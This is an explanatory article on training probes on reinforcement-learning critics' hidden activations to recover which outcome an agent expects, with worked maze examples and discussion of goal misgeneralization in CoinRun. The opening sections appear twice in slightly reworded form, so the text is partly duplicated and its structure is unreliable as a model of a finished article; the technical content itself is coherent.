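# Probing a critic's hidden states for the outcome the agent expects

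## Critics, expected reward and probes

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act by trial and error, guided only by a numerical reward. Many agents contain a critic, which is a network, or one output of a network, that learns to estimate how much reward is still to come. The estimate is a single number, so it doesn't show where the reward will come from. Some researchers therefore train small models, called probes, on the network's internal activations to recover which goal the agent will reach, how many items it will collect, or how far off the reward is.

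### Value and how a critic learns it

At each time step t, the agent is in a state s_t, the current situation in the game. In a maze game, the state is the layout of the walls and the positions of the mouse and the cheese. The agent takes an action, the game moves to a new state s_(t+1), and the agent receives a reward r_(t+1), which in many games is zero on almost every step. The agent's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. An episode is one run of the game from start to finish.

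Later rewards count for less than sooner ones. A discount factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, sets how much less, because each further step of delay multiplies a reward by γ. The value of a state is the average discounted reward that follows it:

V(s_t) = E[ Σ_k γ^k r_(t+k+1) ] = E[ r_(t+1) + γ r_(t+2) + γ² r_(t+3) + … ]

The E is an average over everything random, including the agent's own choices. Value therefore depends on the policy. The same maze has a high value for an agent that heads straight for the cheese and a low one for an agent that wanders. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) point out in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* that people often call the critic "the value function", although it only approximates that function. The two can differ, sometimes badly. "Value" without qualification means the critic's output.

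Temporal-difference learning updates a critic after each step, instead of waiting for the episode to end and moving the earlier estimates toward the total discounted reward. It uses the fact that the value of a state equals the average of the next reward plus γ times the value of the next state. The training algorithm computes the error r_(t+1) + γV(s_(t+1)) − V(s_t) and adjusts the critic's weights to shrink it, so the critic trains partly on its own later estimate. Suppose γ is 1/2 and a new critic outputs 0 everywhere. When the mouse first reaches a cheese worth 8, the state one move before the cheese gets a target of 8. On later visits, the state two moves before it gets a target of half the critic's current output for the next state. The correction spreads backwards until the estimates for the states one to four moves before the cheese settle at 8, 4, 2 and 1. Many agents use targets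 that mix several steps of real reward with a later estimate, but these targets are still computed only from rewards and estimates, without a label for the source of the reward.

### Separate networks and shared torsos

A critic usually works alongside an actor, the network or output head that chooses actions. During training, if an action turns out better than the critic estimated, the algorithm makes that action more likely. After training, a standard actor-critic agent chooses actions from the actor's output alone, so deleting the critic's output would not change its behavior. An experiment that changes the agent's actions therefore does not by itself show anything about the critic's value estimate.

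Designers lay the two out in one of two ways. The actor and the critic can be separate networks, each with its own layers, or a common stack of hidden layers, the shared torso, can feed two small output heads. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the paper behind the A3C algorithm, describes a typical shared layout. A convolutional network has one output for the action probabilities and one linear output for the value, with all the earlier layers in common. "Linear" here means

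V = w·h + b

where h is the hidden state (the list of activations in the last hidden layer), w is a list of learned weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The head multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the products, and adds b.

Very different hidden states can give the same V under this formula. For example, in a toy network with two activations, weights w = (1, 1) and b = 0, the hidden states (1, 0) and (0, 1) both give a value of 1. The hidden state can therefore contain information that can't be recovered from V. Whether the hidden states of trained networks contain anything interesting beyond V is an empirical question.

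Whether the actor and critic share a torso affects what a probe's result means. In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) give the example of an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. The actor's features need only distinguish parts to accept from parts to reject, but the reward still to come also depends on other things, such as how many parts are left. The group then measured mutual information, which quantifies how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, in agents trained with PPO (proximal policy optimization, a widely used actor-critic algorithm) on Procgen, a suite of procedurally generated video games. Compared with a shared torso, using separate networks raised the information about value by 41% in the critic's features and by 37% in the actor's. Information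 about the action the agent had just taken rose by 23% in the actor's features and fell by 48% in the critic's.

When an actor and critic share a torso, a successful probe on it may be decoding information that the torso learned through training the actor. Much of the existing evidence comes from such networks, so it may not apply to a critic with its own layers.

### What the number leaves out

Suppose a maze contains a cheese worth 8 and a coin worth 4, and the episode ends when the mouse reaches either. The discount factor γ is 1/2, and a reward on the first move is not discounted. In one state, the mouse will reach the cheese on its fourth move, so the value is 8 × (1/2)³ = 1. In another, it will reach the coin on its third move, so the value is 4 × (1/2)² = 1.

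| | Cheese (8) on the fourth move | Coin (4) on the third move |
|---|---|---|
| Value at the start | 1 | 1 |
| After one move | 2 | 2 |
| After two moves | 4 | 4 |
| After three moves | 8 | 0 (coin collected, episode over) |

A perfect critic outputs 1 in both cases. Watching its output for longer does not help much to tell them apart, because the two sequences of outputs are identical until the agent has collected the coin. Chance adds more possibilities, since a situation where the agent is equally likely to get the cheese on the third move or nothing also has a value of 1.

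In *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2024) describe a similar case with a drone and a discount factor of 0.95. If the drone flies up, it gets a treasure chest worth 4 after a delay. If it flies down, it gets four coins worth 1 each, one after another. The estimated values are 3.26 for flying up and 3.52 for flying down, which are close despite the different timing of the rewards. Each estimate is a sum of expected rewards, and the individual rewards cannot be recovered from it. The researchers therefore retrain the agent with a longer output that lists the expected reward at each of the next N steps. This shows when rewards are expected but not where they come from, and unlike probing, it requires changing the trained network.

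### Why people want the missing information

An agent can do well in training and still have learned a goal other than the intended one. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) showed this in CoinRun, a platform game in which the only reward is 10 for collecting a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran competently to the end of the level.

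Across 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin in view, the critic's output was much higher at the end of the level than anywhere else, and the coin made no discernible difference. Nobody could have seen this from the critic's output in ordinary training levels, because the coin and the wall appeared together, so a high value near the end could have been a response to either.

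The actor and the critic failed in different ways. The researchers built levels with an end wall that the agent could walk through. The critic's output peaked just before the wall, but the agent continued through it all 114 times it got there. The actor's behavior is therefore a poor guide to what the critic's value depends on, at least outside the conditions of training. This result comes from one game, so it may not hold for all actor-critic agents.

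## Critics, expected reward and probes

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error, guided only by a numerical reward. Many agents contain a critic, which is a network, or one output of a network, that learns to estimate how much reward is still to come. The estimate is a single number, so it doesn't show where the reward will come from. Some researchers therefore train small models, called probes, on the network's internal activations to recover details the number leaves out, such as which goal the agent will reach, how many items it will collect, or how far off the reward is.

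### Value and how a critic learns it

At each time step t, the agent is in a state s_t, which is the current situation. In a maze game, the state is the layout of the walls and the positions of the mouse and the cheese. The agent takes an action, the game moves to a new state s_(t+1), and the agent receives a reward r_(t+1), which in many games is zero on almost every step. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each state. An episode is one run of the game from start to finish.

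Later rewards count for less than sooner ones. A discount factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, sets how much less, because each further step of delay multiplies a reward by γ. The value of a state is the average discounted reward that follows it:

V(s_t) = E[ Σ_k γ^k r_(t+k+1) ] = E[ r_(t+1) + γ r_(t+2) + γ² r_(t+3) + … ]

The E stands for an average over everything that depends on chance, including the randomness in the agent's choices, so value depends on the policy. The same maze has a high value for an agent that heads straight for the cheese and a low one for an agent that wanders. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) point out in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* that people often call the critic itself "the value function", although it only approximates that function. The two can differ, sometimes badly. "Value" without qualification means the critic's output.

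Temporal-difference learning updates a critic after each step, instead of waiting for the episode to end and moving earlier estimates toward the total discounted reward. It uses the fact that the value of a state equals the average of the next reward plus γ times the value of the next state. The training algorithm computes the error r_(t+1) + γV(s_(t+1)) − V(s_t) and adjusts the critic's weights to shrink it, so the critic trains partly on its own later estimate. Suppose γ is 1/2 and an untrained critic outputs 0 everywhere. When the mouse first reaches a cheese worth 8, the state one move before the cheese gets a target of 8. On later visits, the state two moves before it gets a target of half the critic's current estimate for the next state. The correction spreads backwards until the estimates for the states one to four moves before the cheese settle at 8, 4, 2 and 1. Many agents use targets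 that mix several steps of real reward with a later estimate, but these also contain only rewards and estimates, with no label for the source of the reward.

### Separate networks and shared torsos

A critic usually works alongside an actor, the network or output head that chooses actions. During training, if an action turns out better than the critic's estimate, the algorithm makes that action more likely. After training, a standard actor-critic agent chooses actions from the actor's output alone, so deleting the critic's output would not change its behavior. An experiment that changes the agent's actions therefore does not by itself show anything about the critic's value estimate.

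Designers lay the two out in one of two ways. The actor and the critic can be separate networks, each with its own layers, or a common stack of hidden layers, the shared torso, can feed two small output heads. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the paper behind the A3C algorithm, describes a typical shared layout. A convolutional network has one output for the action probabilities and one linear output for the value, with all the earlier layers in common. "Linear" here means

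V = w·h + b

where h is the hidden state (the list of activations in the last hidden layer), w is a list of learned weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The head multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the products, and adds b.

Very different hidden states can give the same V under this formula. In a toy network with two activations, weights w = (1, 1) and b = 0, the hidden states (1, 0) and (0, 1) both give a value of 1. Hidden states can therefore contain information that cannot be recovered from V. Whether those of trained networks contain anything interesting beyond V has to be tested empirically.

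What a probe's result means depends partly on whether the actor and critic share a torso or have separate ones. In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) give the example of an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. To act well, the actor only needs features that distinguish parts to accept from parts to reject. The reward still to come also depends on other things, such as how many parts are left. The group then trained an agent with PPO (proximal policy optimization, a widely used actor-critic algorithm) on Procgen, a suite of procedurally generated video games, and measured mutual information, which is how much information one variable carries about another. Compared with a shared torso, separate torsos raised the information about value by 41% in the critic's features and by 37% in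 the actor's. Information about which action the agent had just taken rose by 23% in the actor's features and fell by 48% in the critic's.

When an actor and critic share a torso, a probe on that torso may succeed by picking up information that is there because the actor uses it. Much of the existing evidence comes from shared networks, and it does not necessarily apply to a critic with its own layers.

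### What the number leaves out

Suppose a maze with γ = 1/2 holds a cheese worth 8 and a coin worth 4, and the episode ends when the mouse reaches either. In one state the mouse is heading for the cheese and will reach it on the fourth move. A reward on the first move isn't discounted, so the cheese is discounted three times and the state's value is 8 × (1/2)³ = 1. In another state the mouse is heading for the coin and will reach it on the third move, so the value is 4 × (1/2)² = 1.

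| | Cheese (8) on the fourth move | Coin (4) on the third move |
|---|---|---|
| Value at the start | 1 | 1 |
| After one move | 2 | 2 |
| After two moves | 4 | 4 |
| After three moves | 8 | 0 (episode over) |

A perfect critic outputs 1 in both cases. Watching its output for longer does not help much, because the outputs in the two cases stay identical until the mouse has the coin. A perfect critic would also output 1 for an even gamble between the cheese on the third move and nothing.

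Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, give a similar example with a drone and a discount factor of 0.95. If the drone flies up, it gets a treasure chest worth 4 after a delay. If it flies down, it gets four coins worth 1 each, one after another. The estimates for the two actions are close, at 3.26 and 3.52, though the first reflects one late reward and the second a series of earlier ones. Each estimate is the sum of the separate expected rewards, which cannot be recovered from the sum. They therefore retrain the agent with a longer output that lists the expected reward at each of the next N steps. The list shows when rewards are expected but not where they come from, and producing it requires changing the network, whereas probing leaves the trained network as it is.

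### Why people want the missing information

An agent can do well in training and still have learned a goal other than the intended one. Langosco, Koch and colleagues showed this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) using CoinRun, a platform game in which the only reward is 10 for collecting a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it, the agent generally ignored it and ran competently to the end of the level.

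They then tested the critic on 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin in view. The critic's value was much higher at the end of the level than anywhere else, and the coin made no discernible difference. Nobody could have seen this from the value in ordinary training levels, because the coin and the wall appeared together at the end, so a high value there could have been a response to either.

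The actor and the critic had gone wrong in different ways. The researchers built levels with an end wall that the agent could walk through. The critic's output peaked just before the wall, but the agent went through the wall all 114 times it got there. This is only one game, but it shows that an agent's behavior can be a poor guide to what its critic's value depends on.

More varied training helps. In the same experiments, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly improved generalization. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which replicated the result, reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could handle coins placed anywhere. But someone has to know beforehand which two features to separate.

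Tests that edit the input and measure the change in the critic's value also depend on a person guessing which feature to edit. Naderi and colleagues tested a PPO agent in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional Minecraft, where collecting a diamond requires an iron pickaxe. They took 3,483 states from just before a successful collection and removed the diamond, the pickaxe or both. In 95.6% of the states the critic's output was highest with both present, so it had learned the rule. It also used late-game inventories as a cruder cue. Swapping one into an observation lowered the value in both early and late scenes for 89.1% of episode pairs, and the researchers warn that a shortcut like this could lead a more consequential agent to misjudge situations. Probing also requires someone to choose what to look for, but it can be done on an unaltered game.

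Sometimes an agent has no single learned goal. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a mouse whose cheese had always been near the top-right corner in training. When the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, the mouse went for the cheese in some mazes and for the corner in others. For an agent like this, it is useful to know which one it will go for in a given maze.

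### Probes and their scores

A probe is a small, often linear model that takes a network's activations as input and predicts a label. Here the label is an outcome, such as "cheese" or "coin", which the researcher records by letting the episode play out. The network's weights stay frozen while the probe trains, and the researcher scores the probe on examples not used in training.

Accuracy, a common score for probes, is the share of predictions that are right. It means little without the majority rate, which is the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) rescales accuracy as (accuracy − majority) / (1 − majority), so that 0 is no better than the majority rate and 1 is perfect. In the maze study, Mini and colleagues used three distances measured in the maze, and no activations, to predict with 82.4% accuracy whether the mouse would reach the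 cheese. Always answering "yes" scored 71.4%, so the rescaled score is about 0.38.

F1 is a useful score for probes that detect rare events. It combines precision (the share of the probe's positive predictions that are correct) with recall (the share of real events it detects) as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). If an event occurs in one state out of a hundred, a probe that always predicts "no" has 99% accuracy but, by the usual convention, an F1 of 0.

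R² measures how well a probe predicts a quantity, such as the number of moves until a reward. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no better than always guessing the average, and scores on new data can be negative. R² also needs a baseline for comparison. *Hidden States as Value Gradients* (2026) tested whether recurrent networks, which carry a memory from step to step, encode how the best achievable value changes as the state changes. Predicting from the true state alone gave an R² of 0.870 along optimal trajectories, so a high score from the hidden state could mean only that the network tracks the state.

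A good probe score shows that the hidden states contain the information, but not that the network uses it. *Represented but Not Used* (2026) reports that linear probes could read the relative worth of the available actions from the hidden states of language-model agents, yet that ordering did not determine which actions the agents took. Similarly, a probe might find "cheese" in a critic's hidden state while the critic computes the value from something else, such as the distance to a wall. Testing whether the critic uses the information requires an intervention, which means deliberately editing the activations and checking what changes downstream. Most published interventions on game-playing agents have tested the effect on the action, not the value.

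For any outcome a critic's value might depend on, we can test whether the outcome is decodable and whether it is used. It is decodable if a probe can predict it from the hidden activations better than suitable controls allow. It is used if changing its representation inside the network changes the value by the amount the outcome is worth.

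## What it means for a critic to expect an outcome

A researcher has to define "the expected outcome" before testing whether a critic's value depends on it. The phrase could refer to at least five things, and a probe with a high score might be detecting any of them.

Suppose a maze contains a cheese worth 8, a coin worth 4 and a pit worth 0, and the episode ends when the mouse reaches any of them. The discount factor is 1/2, the floor is slippery, and the mouse is not well trained. It heads for the coin and reaches it on the third move in 60% of episodes. In 30% it slides into another corridor and reaches the cheese on the second move. In the other 10% it falls into the pit. The researcher records only one episode, and it is one in which the mouse falls into the pit.

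| What a probe might be reading | Answer in this state |
|---|---|
| A present fact | The cheese is in the top-left corner |
| The outcome that in fact follows | Pit |
| The probability of each outcome | Coin 60%, cheese 30%, pit 10% |
| The outcome whose reward makes up most of the value | Cheese |
| The outcome the actor is steering towards | Coin |

A network can represent the cheese's position without predicting anything, because the position is visible in the image of the maze. Mini and colleagues found eleven channels (grids of activations) in their mouse's network that track the cheese, although the mouse sometimes ignores the cheese and goes to the corner. So decoding the cheese's position from a network does not show that the network represents the mouse getting the cheese.

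The actor's target can also differ from the source of the reward. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, describes an agent trained on Heist, a maze game with a gem behind up to three locks. The agent has to collect blue, green and red keys in that order. A linear probe on one layer identified the agent's current target with 99.3% accuracy. At the start of a full level, the target is the blue key, but the reward comes from the gem. Even in mazes without locks, where the agent could walk straight to the gem, it took the blue key first about 93% of the time.

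### Value as a sum over outcomes

The discounted reward that follows a state in one particular episode is called the return. Value is the average return, and it can be split up by outcome:

V(s) = Σ_o P(o | s) · E[return | o, s]

P(o | s) is the probability that outcome o follows state s under the current policy, and E[return | o, s] is the average return when it does. The outcomes must cover every possibility without overlapping, so one of them must be getting no reward. If an episode can bring several rewards, each combination counts as a separate outcome.

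In the slippery maze, the coin on the third move is worth 4 × (1/2)² = 1 and the cheese on the second move is worth 8 × 1/2 = 4, so

V = 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8

The coin is twice as likely as the cheese, but the cheese contributes 1.2 of the 1.8.

Looking for the largest term works less well when some rewards are negative. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in small mazes where reaching the goal object gave +1, every other step gave −0.1, and the episode stopped after 200 steps. An agent that never reaches the object receives a total reward of −20 before discounting. A 5% chance of that failure contributes −1 to the value, as large in size as the reward for success. In a game like this, it makes more sense to ask how much the value would change if the outcome were worth a different amount.

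The formula holds for any accurate critic, however it computes the value. Training corrects only the total, so a critic could memorize 1.8 for this state without representing the coin, the cheese or their probabilities. The same total can also be split in many ways, such as by goal, by number of moves, or by whether the mouse slipped, and the training target doesn't favor the split that a researcher finds natural.

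Garcin and colleagues derived the most compressed representation that still allows perfect value predictions. It represents all states with the same value identically, so a probe could recover nothing about the outcome beyond what the value implies. In their assembly-line example, this representation does not contain enough information to choose the right action. An actor limited to it would do best to reject every part, because accepting a defective one ends the episode. Training does not force a real critic to compress this far, but a critic can predict values perfectly without retaining any more information than this.

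### Types of outcome label

A researcher can let an episode finish and then label every earlier state with the goal the agent reached. Each label records a single outcome, but similar hidden states can lead to different outcomes, so a probe trained on many episodes learns something closer to a probability. If 60% of similar states lead to the coin, the probe's best output for "coin" is 60%.

In games with many tasks, the label can be what the agent will do next. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* describes probes on an agent that plays Craftax, another two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft. The labels included the next achievement the agent would complete and the next item it would gather or craft. The probes were accurate, but so were baseline probes trained on the raw observation, because the agent's inventory and surroundings often make the next step obvious.

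A label can also describe future moves across a whole board. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto target squares. They gave each square two labels, each of which could be up, down, left, right or never. The first is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, and the second is the direction in which it will next push a box off it. "Never" means that this will not happen again in the episode. An 8×8 board has 64 labels of each kind. They change as the agent moves, and the researchers can fill them in only after the episode ends. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, also used simpler labels for the next box and the next target. In their version of the game, the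 agent gains reward for boxes on targets and loses a little on every step, so different routes of the same length can bring the same total reward.

For items still to be collected, the label is a count:

n_t = n_(t+1) + c_(t+1)

where c_(t+1) is the number of items the agent collects on the next step, and n is 0 at the end of the episode. This count is not the same as the number of items left on the board. The number of empty targets in Sokoban, which Bush and colleagues mention as an example of a concept, is a present fact. It equals the number of targets the agent will go on to fill only if the agent finishes the level and never takes a box off a target.

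The number of steps to the next reward, T, is undefined if no reward comes. The researcher can cap T, add a "never" label, or leave those episodes out. If they are left out, the probe learns to predict T only on the assumption that a reward will arrive.

A discounted event label combines whether something will happen with how soon. Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, used such labels to find signs of plans 30 to 90 seconds ahead in OpenAI Five, a system that plays the team strategy game Dota 2. The formula is

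y_t = max(γ · y_(t+1), x_t)

where x_t is 1 if the event, such as the destruction of a tower, happens on the next frame, and 0 otherwise. Working backwards from the event, the label is 1 just before it, then γ, then γ², and so on. An event T steps away has a label of γ^T, and an event that never happens has a label of 0. The researchers used γ = 1 − 1/900. Each step lasts about 0.133 seconds, so an event 60 seconds away is about 451 steps away:

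y = (1 − 1/900)^451 ≈ 0.61

By the same calculation, the label is about 0.78 at 30 seconds and 0.47 at 90 seconds. The label's γ is chosen separately from the agent's own discount factor. OpenAI Five trained with γ = 1 − 1/6300, which discounts a reward a minute away to about 93% of its full value. A label of 0.61 therefore does not measure how much the event contributes to the agent's value.

The probe's output also mixes probability with delay. An output of 0.61 could mean that a tower is certain to fall in 60 seconds, or that it has a roughly 66% chance of falling in 10 seconds and otherwise will not fall at all.

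Because of the "max", only the nearest event counts. For rewards, Raiman and colleagues used a sum instead, y_t = γ · y_(t+1) + x_t. If one tower will fall in 60 seconds and another in 120, the first formula gives 0.61, and the sum gives 0.97 if each tower counts as 1. With γ set to 1, the sum is the number of events to come.

The probes were trained on 34-second slices of play, so an event a minute away was always outside the slice. The label for such an event came from the probe's own discounted prediction at the end of the slice, much as temporal-difference learning uses a critic's later estimate. Labels for distant events were therefore partly predictions rather than records of what happened.

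### One goal, two goals and chance

In a maze with one cheese and a mouse that always reaches it, "will reach the cheese" is true in every episode, so a probe has nothing to learn. The mouse's final square varies from maze to maze, but it is always the cheese's current square. A probe that predicts it accurately could therefore be detecting the cheese's position, the mouse's future or the actor's target. Telling these apart requires episodes in which the mouse fails or goes somewhere else.

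A maze with two goals provides such episodes. Brown and Young trained their agents to reach one object at a time, then put them in mazes with two objects. They ran 100 episodes for each pair and recorded how often the agent reached each object first and how often it reached neither. The "neither" category also matters for the cheese-seeking mouse, since Mini and colleagues report that in some mazes it goes to neither the cheese nor the corner.

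These frequencies are averages over many mazes, so they do not give P(o | s) for any one state. If an agent reaches the red cross in 70 of 100 episodes, it might have a 70% chance in every maze, or it might be certain to reach the cross in 70 mazes and certain not to in the other 30. A researcher would have to restart the agent many times from the same saved state to tell which. If the game and the agent's choices are both deterministic, every restart from a given state ends the same way, so each probability is 0 or 1.

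The agents' preferences were also quite regular. In about 90% of the pairs not used for fitting, a single score for each object correctly predicted which of the two an agent would reach more often. A probe could thus predict the agent's choice fairly well from the identities of the two objects, which are facts about the present.

Chance events limit how accurate any probe can be. Suppose a chest contains a reward of 8 half the time, and the game decides only when the agent opens it. Before then, no probe can expect to beat 50% accuracy, so a probe would score the same on a critic that represents the odds perfectly as on one that represents nothing about the chest. To tell these critics apart, the researcher needs states with different odds and has to check the probe's probabilities. Among states where the probe outputs 80%, the reward should arrive about 80% of the time. In one Dota 2 scene,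 Raiman and colleagues saw a character narrowly escape after their probe had predicted its death. The prediction was wrong, but it may have been a good estimate of the danger.

A standard critic gives the chest the same value as a certain reward of 4. *Unleashing Flow Policies with Distributional Critics* (2025) proposes a critic that learns the whole distribution of returns. This critic would distinguish the chest from the certain reward, but it would not distinguish a cheese from a coin with the same return.

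### When the actor and critic disagree about the goal

Suppose the cheese was always in the top-right corner during training and is now at the bottom left. The actor steers to the top-right corner and ends up there, with no cheese. The critic's value is high because it reflects a different outcome, reaching the cheese.

Since the mouse will not reach the cheese, P(cheese | s) under its current policy is near 0, and so is the true value. The critic's high estimate is therefore wrong, though it would be right for a mouse that goes to the cheese. A probe trained on recorded outcomes would learn to predict "corner" in this state. It might do so very accurately by decoding the actor's target from a shared torso, but "corner" would be the wrong explanation for the critic's high estimate.

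This case is hypothetical. Langosco and colleagues reported that the mouse walked to the corner of the maze, but they reported no measurements of its critic. They measured the disagreement between actor and critic in CoinRun, where the critic's output peaked at the end wall and the actor ran on through it. They describe the actor's goal as moving right and the critic's as getting to the wall. An actor that followed the critic would have stayed at the wall, or turned back after passing through.

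They conclude that the actor and critic have different inductive biases, so they tend to learn different things from the same experience. They also warn that an actor could pursue the wrong goal even if its critic had learned the true value function. This could still happen with a shared torso, because each output head has its own weights and can rely on different features. The actor and critic can also interfere with each other's training through the shared layers. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), these layers may become poor for improving the policy when the critic's training error dominates, and the critic may become inaccurate when the actor dominates.

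A later CoinRun experiment suggests that the network may not represent the coin at all. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, trained controllers that chose at each step between the agent's action and an expert's. A controller given the game image chose the expert's action 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. A controller given only the hidden state of the agent's policy chose it 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent. This second controller tended to choose the expert's action near ledges, wherever the coin was.

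Trinh and colleagues take this as a sign that the hidden state does not capture the coin's existence. That would fit the earlier finding that the coin did not discernibly change the critic's value. But the evidence is indirect, because asking near ledges worked so well that the controller may have gained little from using information about the coin, even if the hidden state contained it. A probe trained to detect the coin would test this more directly. The experiment also did not measure the critic.

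*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains why ordinary training can leave such errors in place. It proves that a policy pursuing the wrong goal can still be close to optimal on average if too few training levels distinguish that goal from the right one. The theorem is about policies, but similar reasoning applies to critics. If the coin and the wall are almost always together, a critic that responds only to the wall will have a small average error.

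## Why a network trained to output one number might represent outcomes

Reaching the cheese on the fourth move and reaching the coin on the third both give a value of 1, so a critic could use the same hidden state for both without losing accuracy. We couldn't then use a probe to predict which goal the mouse will reach. But there are also reasons to expect at least some layers to contain this information.

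### The case for merging states

State abstraction means treating several states as one. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the example of an agent that has to reach the end of a hallway. Only its position along the hallway affects the best achievable value, so all the positions across the hallway at a given distance from the end can count as a single state. This loses information about where the agent is without making the value estimates less accurate.

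*Return-Based Contrastive Representation Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves a more general version for the value of taking a given action in a given state. It groups state-action pairs that have the same distribution of returns. An estimate based only on the group can then be within (R_max − R_min)/K of the true value, where R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest possible returns and K sets how finely the grouping separates returns. If returns run from 0 to 8 and K is 80, the error is at most 0.1. The cheese and coin states both bring a return of exactly 1, so they can share a group.

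Training does not necessarily make a critic merge states. If the output is linear with weights w, adding a vector u to the last hidden layer leaves the value unchanged when w·u = 0. That layer could use such a direction to distinguish the cheese from the coin without changing the training error.

Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, can favor discarding the unused information. In *The Prevalence of Neural Collapse in Neural Multivariate Regression*, Andriopoulos, Dong and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict numbers from labeled examples, such as a person's age from a photograph. Across six datasets, the last layer's hidden states collapsed towards a space with only as many dimensions as there were numbers to predict, which is a line when there is only one number. The collapse did not happen without weight decay, but a small amount was enough to produce it.

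If every hidden state is a multiple of a fixed direction u, so that h = c·u, then the value is V = c(w·u) + b. Solving for c gives c = (V − b)/(w·u), so the value determines the whole hidden state, and a probe could learn no more from the hidden state than from V. In practice, collapse is only approximate, and a probe can exploit small variations if they are consistent, so a nearly collapsed layer may still contain a decodable outcome.

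These were ordinary prediction tasks, and the evidence from reinforcement learning is less direct. Researchers there have mostly measured effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions in which the hidden states vary appreciably. *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) argues that effective rank falls as a value network fits its targets, and that training on the network's own later estimates makes it fall further. *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not* (2026) covers critics trained with the soft actor-critic algorithm and reports that in 204 of 234 runs, effective rank was highest before training.

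A low rank can make states with different values look alike to the critic, which makes their values harder to learn, as *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out. So a low rank does not mean that the critic has merged only states of equal value. In *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the agents with low-rank features scored less than half the average human score. Their loss of rank looks more like a failure to learn than efficient compression.

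### Why the calculation may need the goal

Even if the last layer has no use for the goal's identity, an earlier layer may need it to calculate the value. In the running example, the value is the goal's worth multiplied by a discount that depends on the distance:

| | Reached on the first move (discount 1) | Reached on the second move (discount 1/2) |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese (worth 8) | 8 | 4 |
| Coin (worth 4) | 4 | 2 |

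The network has to multiply the worth by the discount before the output, because a linear output can only add contributions from the last hidden layer. If that layer had only one activation for the worth and another for the discount, replacing the cheese with the coin would lower the output by the same amount in both columns, but the correct value falls by 4 in the first column and 2 in the second. The closest linear fit gives 7.5, 4.5, 4.5 and 1.5, so it is off by 0.5 in every cell.

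A single ReLU unit, which outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise, is enough here. Let g be 1 for the cheese and 0 for the coin, and let d be the discount. Then

V = 4d + 4·max(0, d + g − 1)

For the coin, the second term is 0 because d is never more than 1, so V = 4d. For the cheese, the second term is 4d, so V = 8d. A toy network could do this in three stages:

| Hidden layer | Cheese on the fourth move | Coin on the third move |
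|---|---|---|
| Goal and discount: (g, d) | (1, 1/8) | (0, 1/4) |
| Discount and product: (d, max(0, d + g − 1)) | (1/8, 1/8) | (1/4, 0) |
| Value only | 1 | 1 |

A probe could identify the goal from either of the first two layers. Even after the multiplication, the second activation is positive for the cheese and 0 for the coin. The goal's identity disappears only when a further layer combines the two activations into the value. Without that layer, the network's output could combine them directly, and the last hidden layer would still distinguish the cheese from the coin.

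The goal may be decodable in the middle of a critic and gone by the last hidden layer, or it may remain. In a plain feedforward network, where each layer receives input only from the one before, a later layer cannot contain information that the earlier one lacked, but it can make information already present easier for a linear probe to read. A linear probe might therefore do badly on the first layers, well in the middle, and badly again near the output. Testing this requires probes on several layers, so a single-layer result such as the 99.3% accuracy in *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* is not enough.

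The critic might also use a shortcut and treat a coin as a cheese that is one move further away, since the coin is worth half as much and each move halves the value. It would then need the coin's identity only briefly, while working out that distance, and could represent it just as a visible fact about the maze. If both objects are in the maze, the critic also needs some information about which one the mouse will reach, but this could be a cue such as which object is closer, rather than an explicit prediction.

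Some evidence from supervised learning fits the prediction about layers. In *Deep Neural Regression Collapse*, Rangamani and Unal (2026) found that collapse also occurs below the last layer, and that layers nearer the output are more likely to show it. They describe a collapsed layer as one that contains only information about the target. But the collapse they found depended on weight decay too. With too little weight decay, their driving network predicted speed and steering well without collapsing. They did not test critics or probe for intermediate quantities such as a goal's identity.

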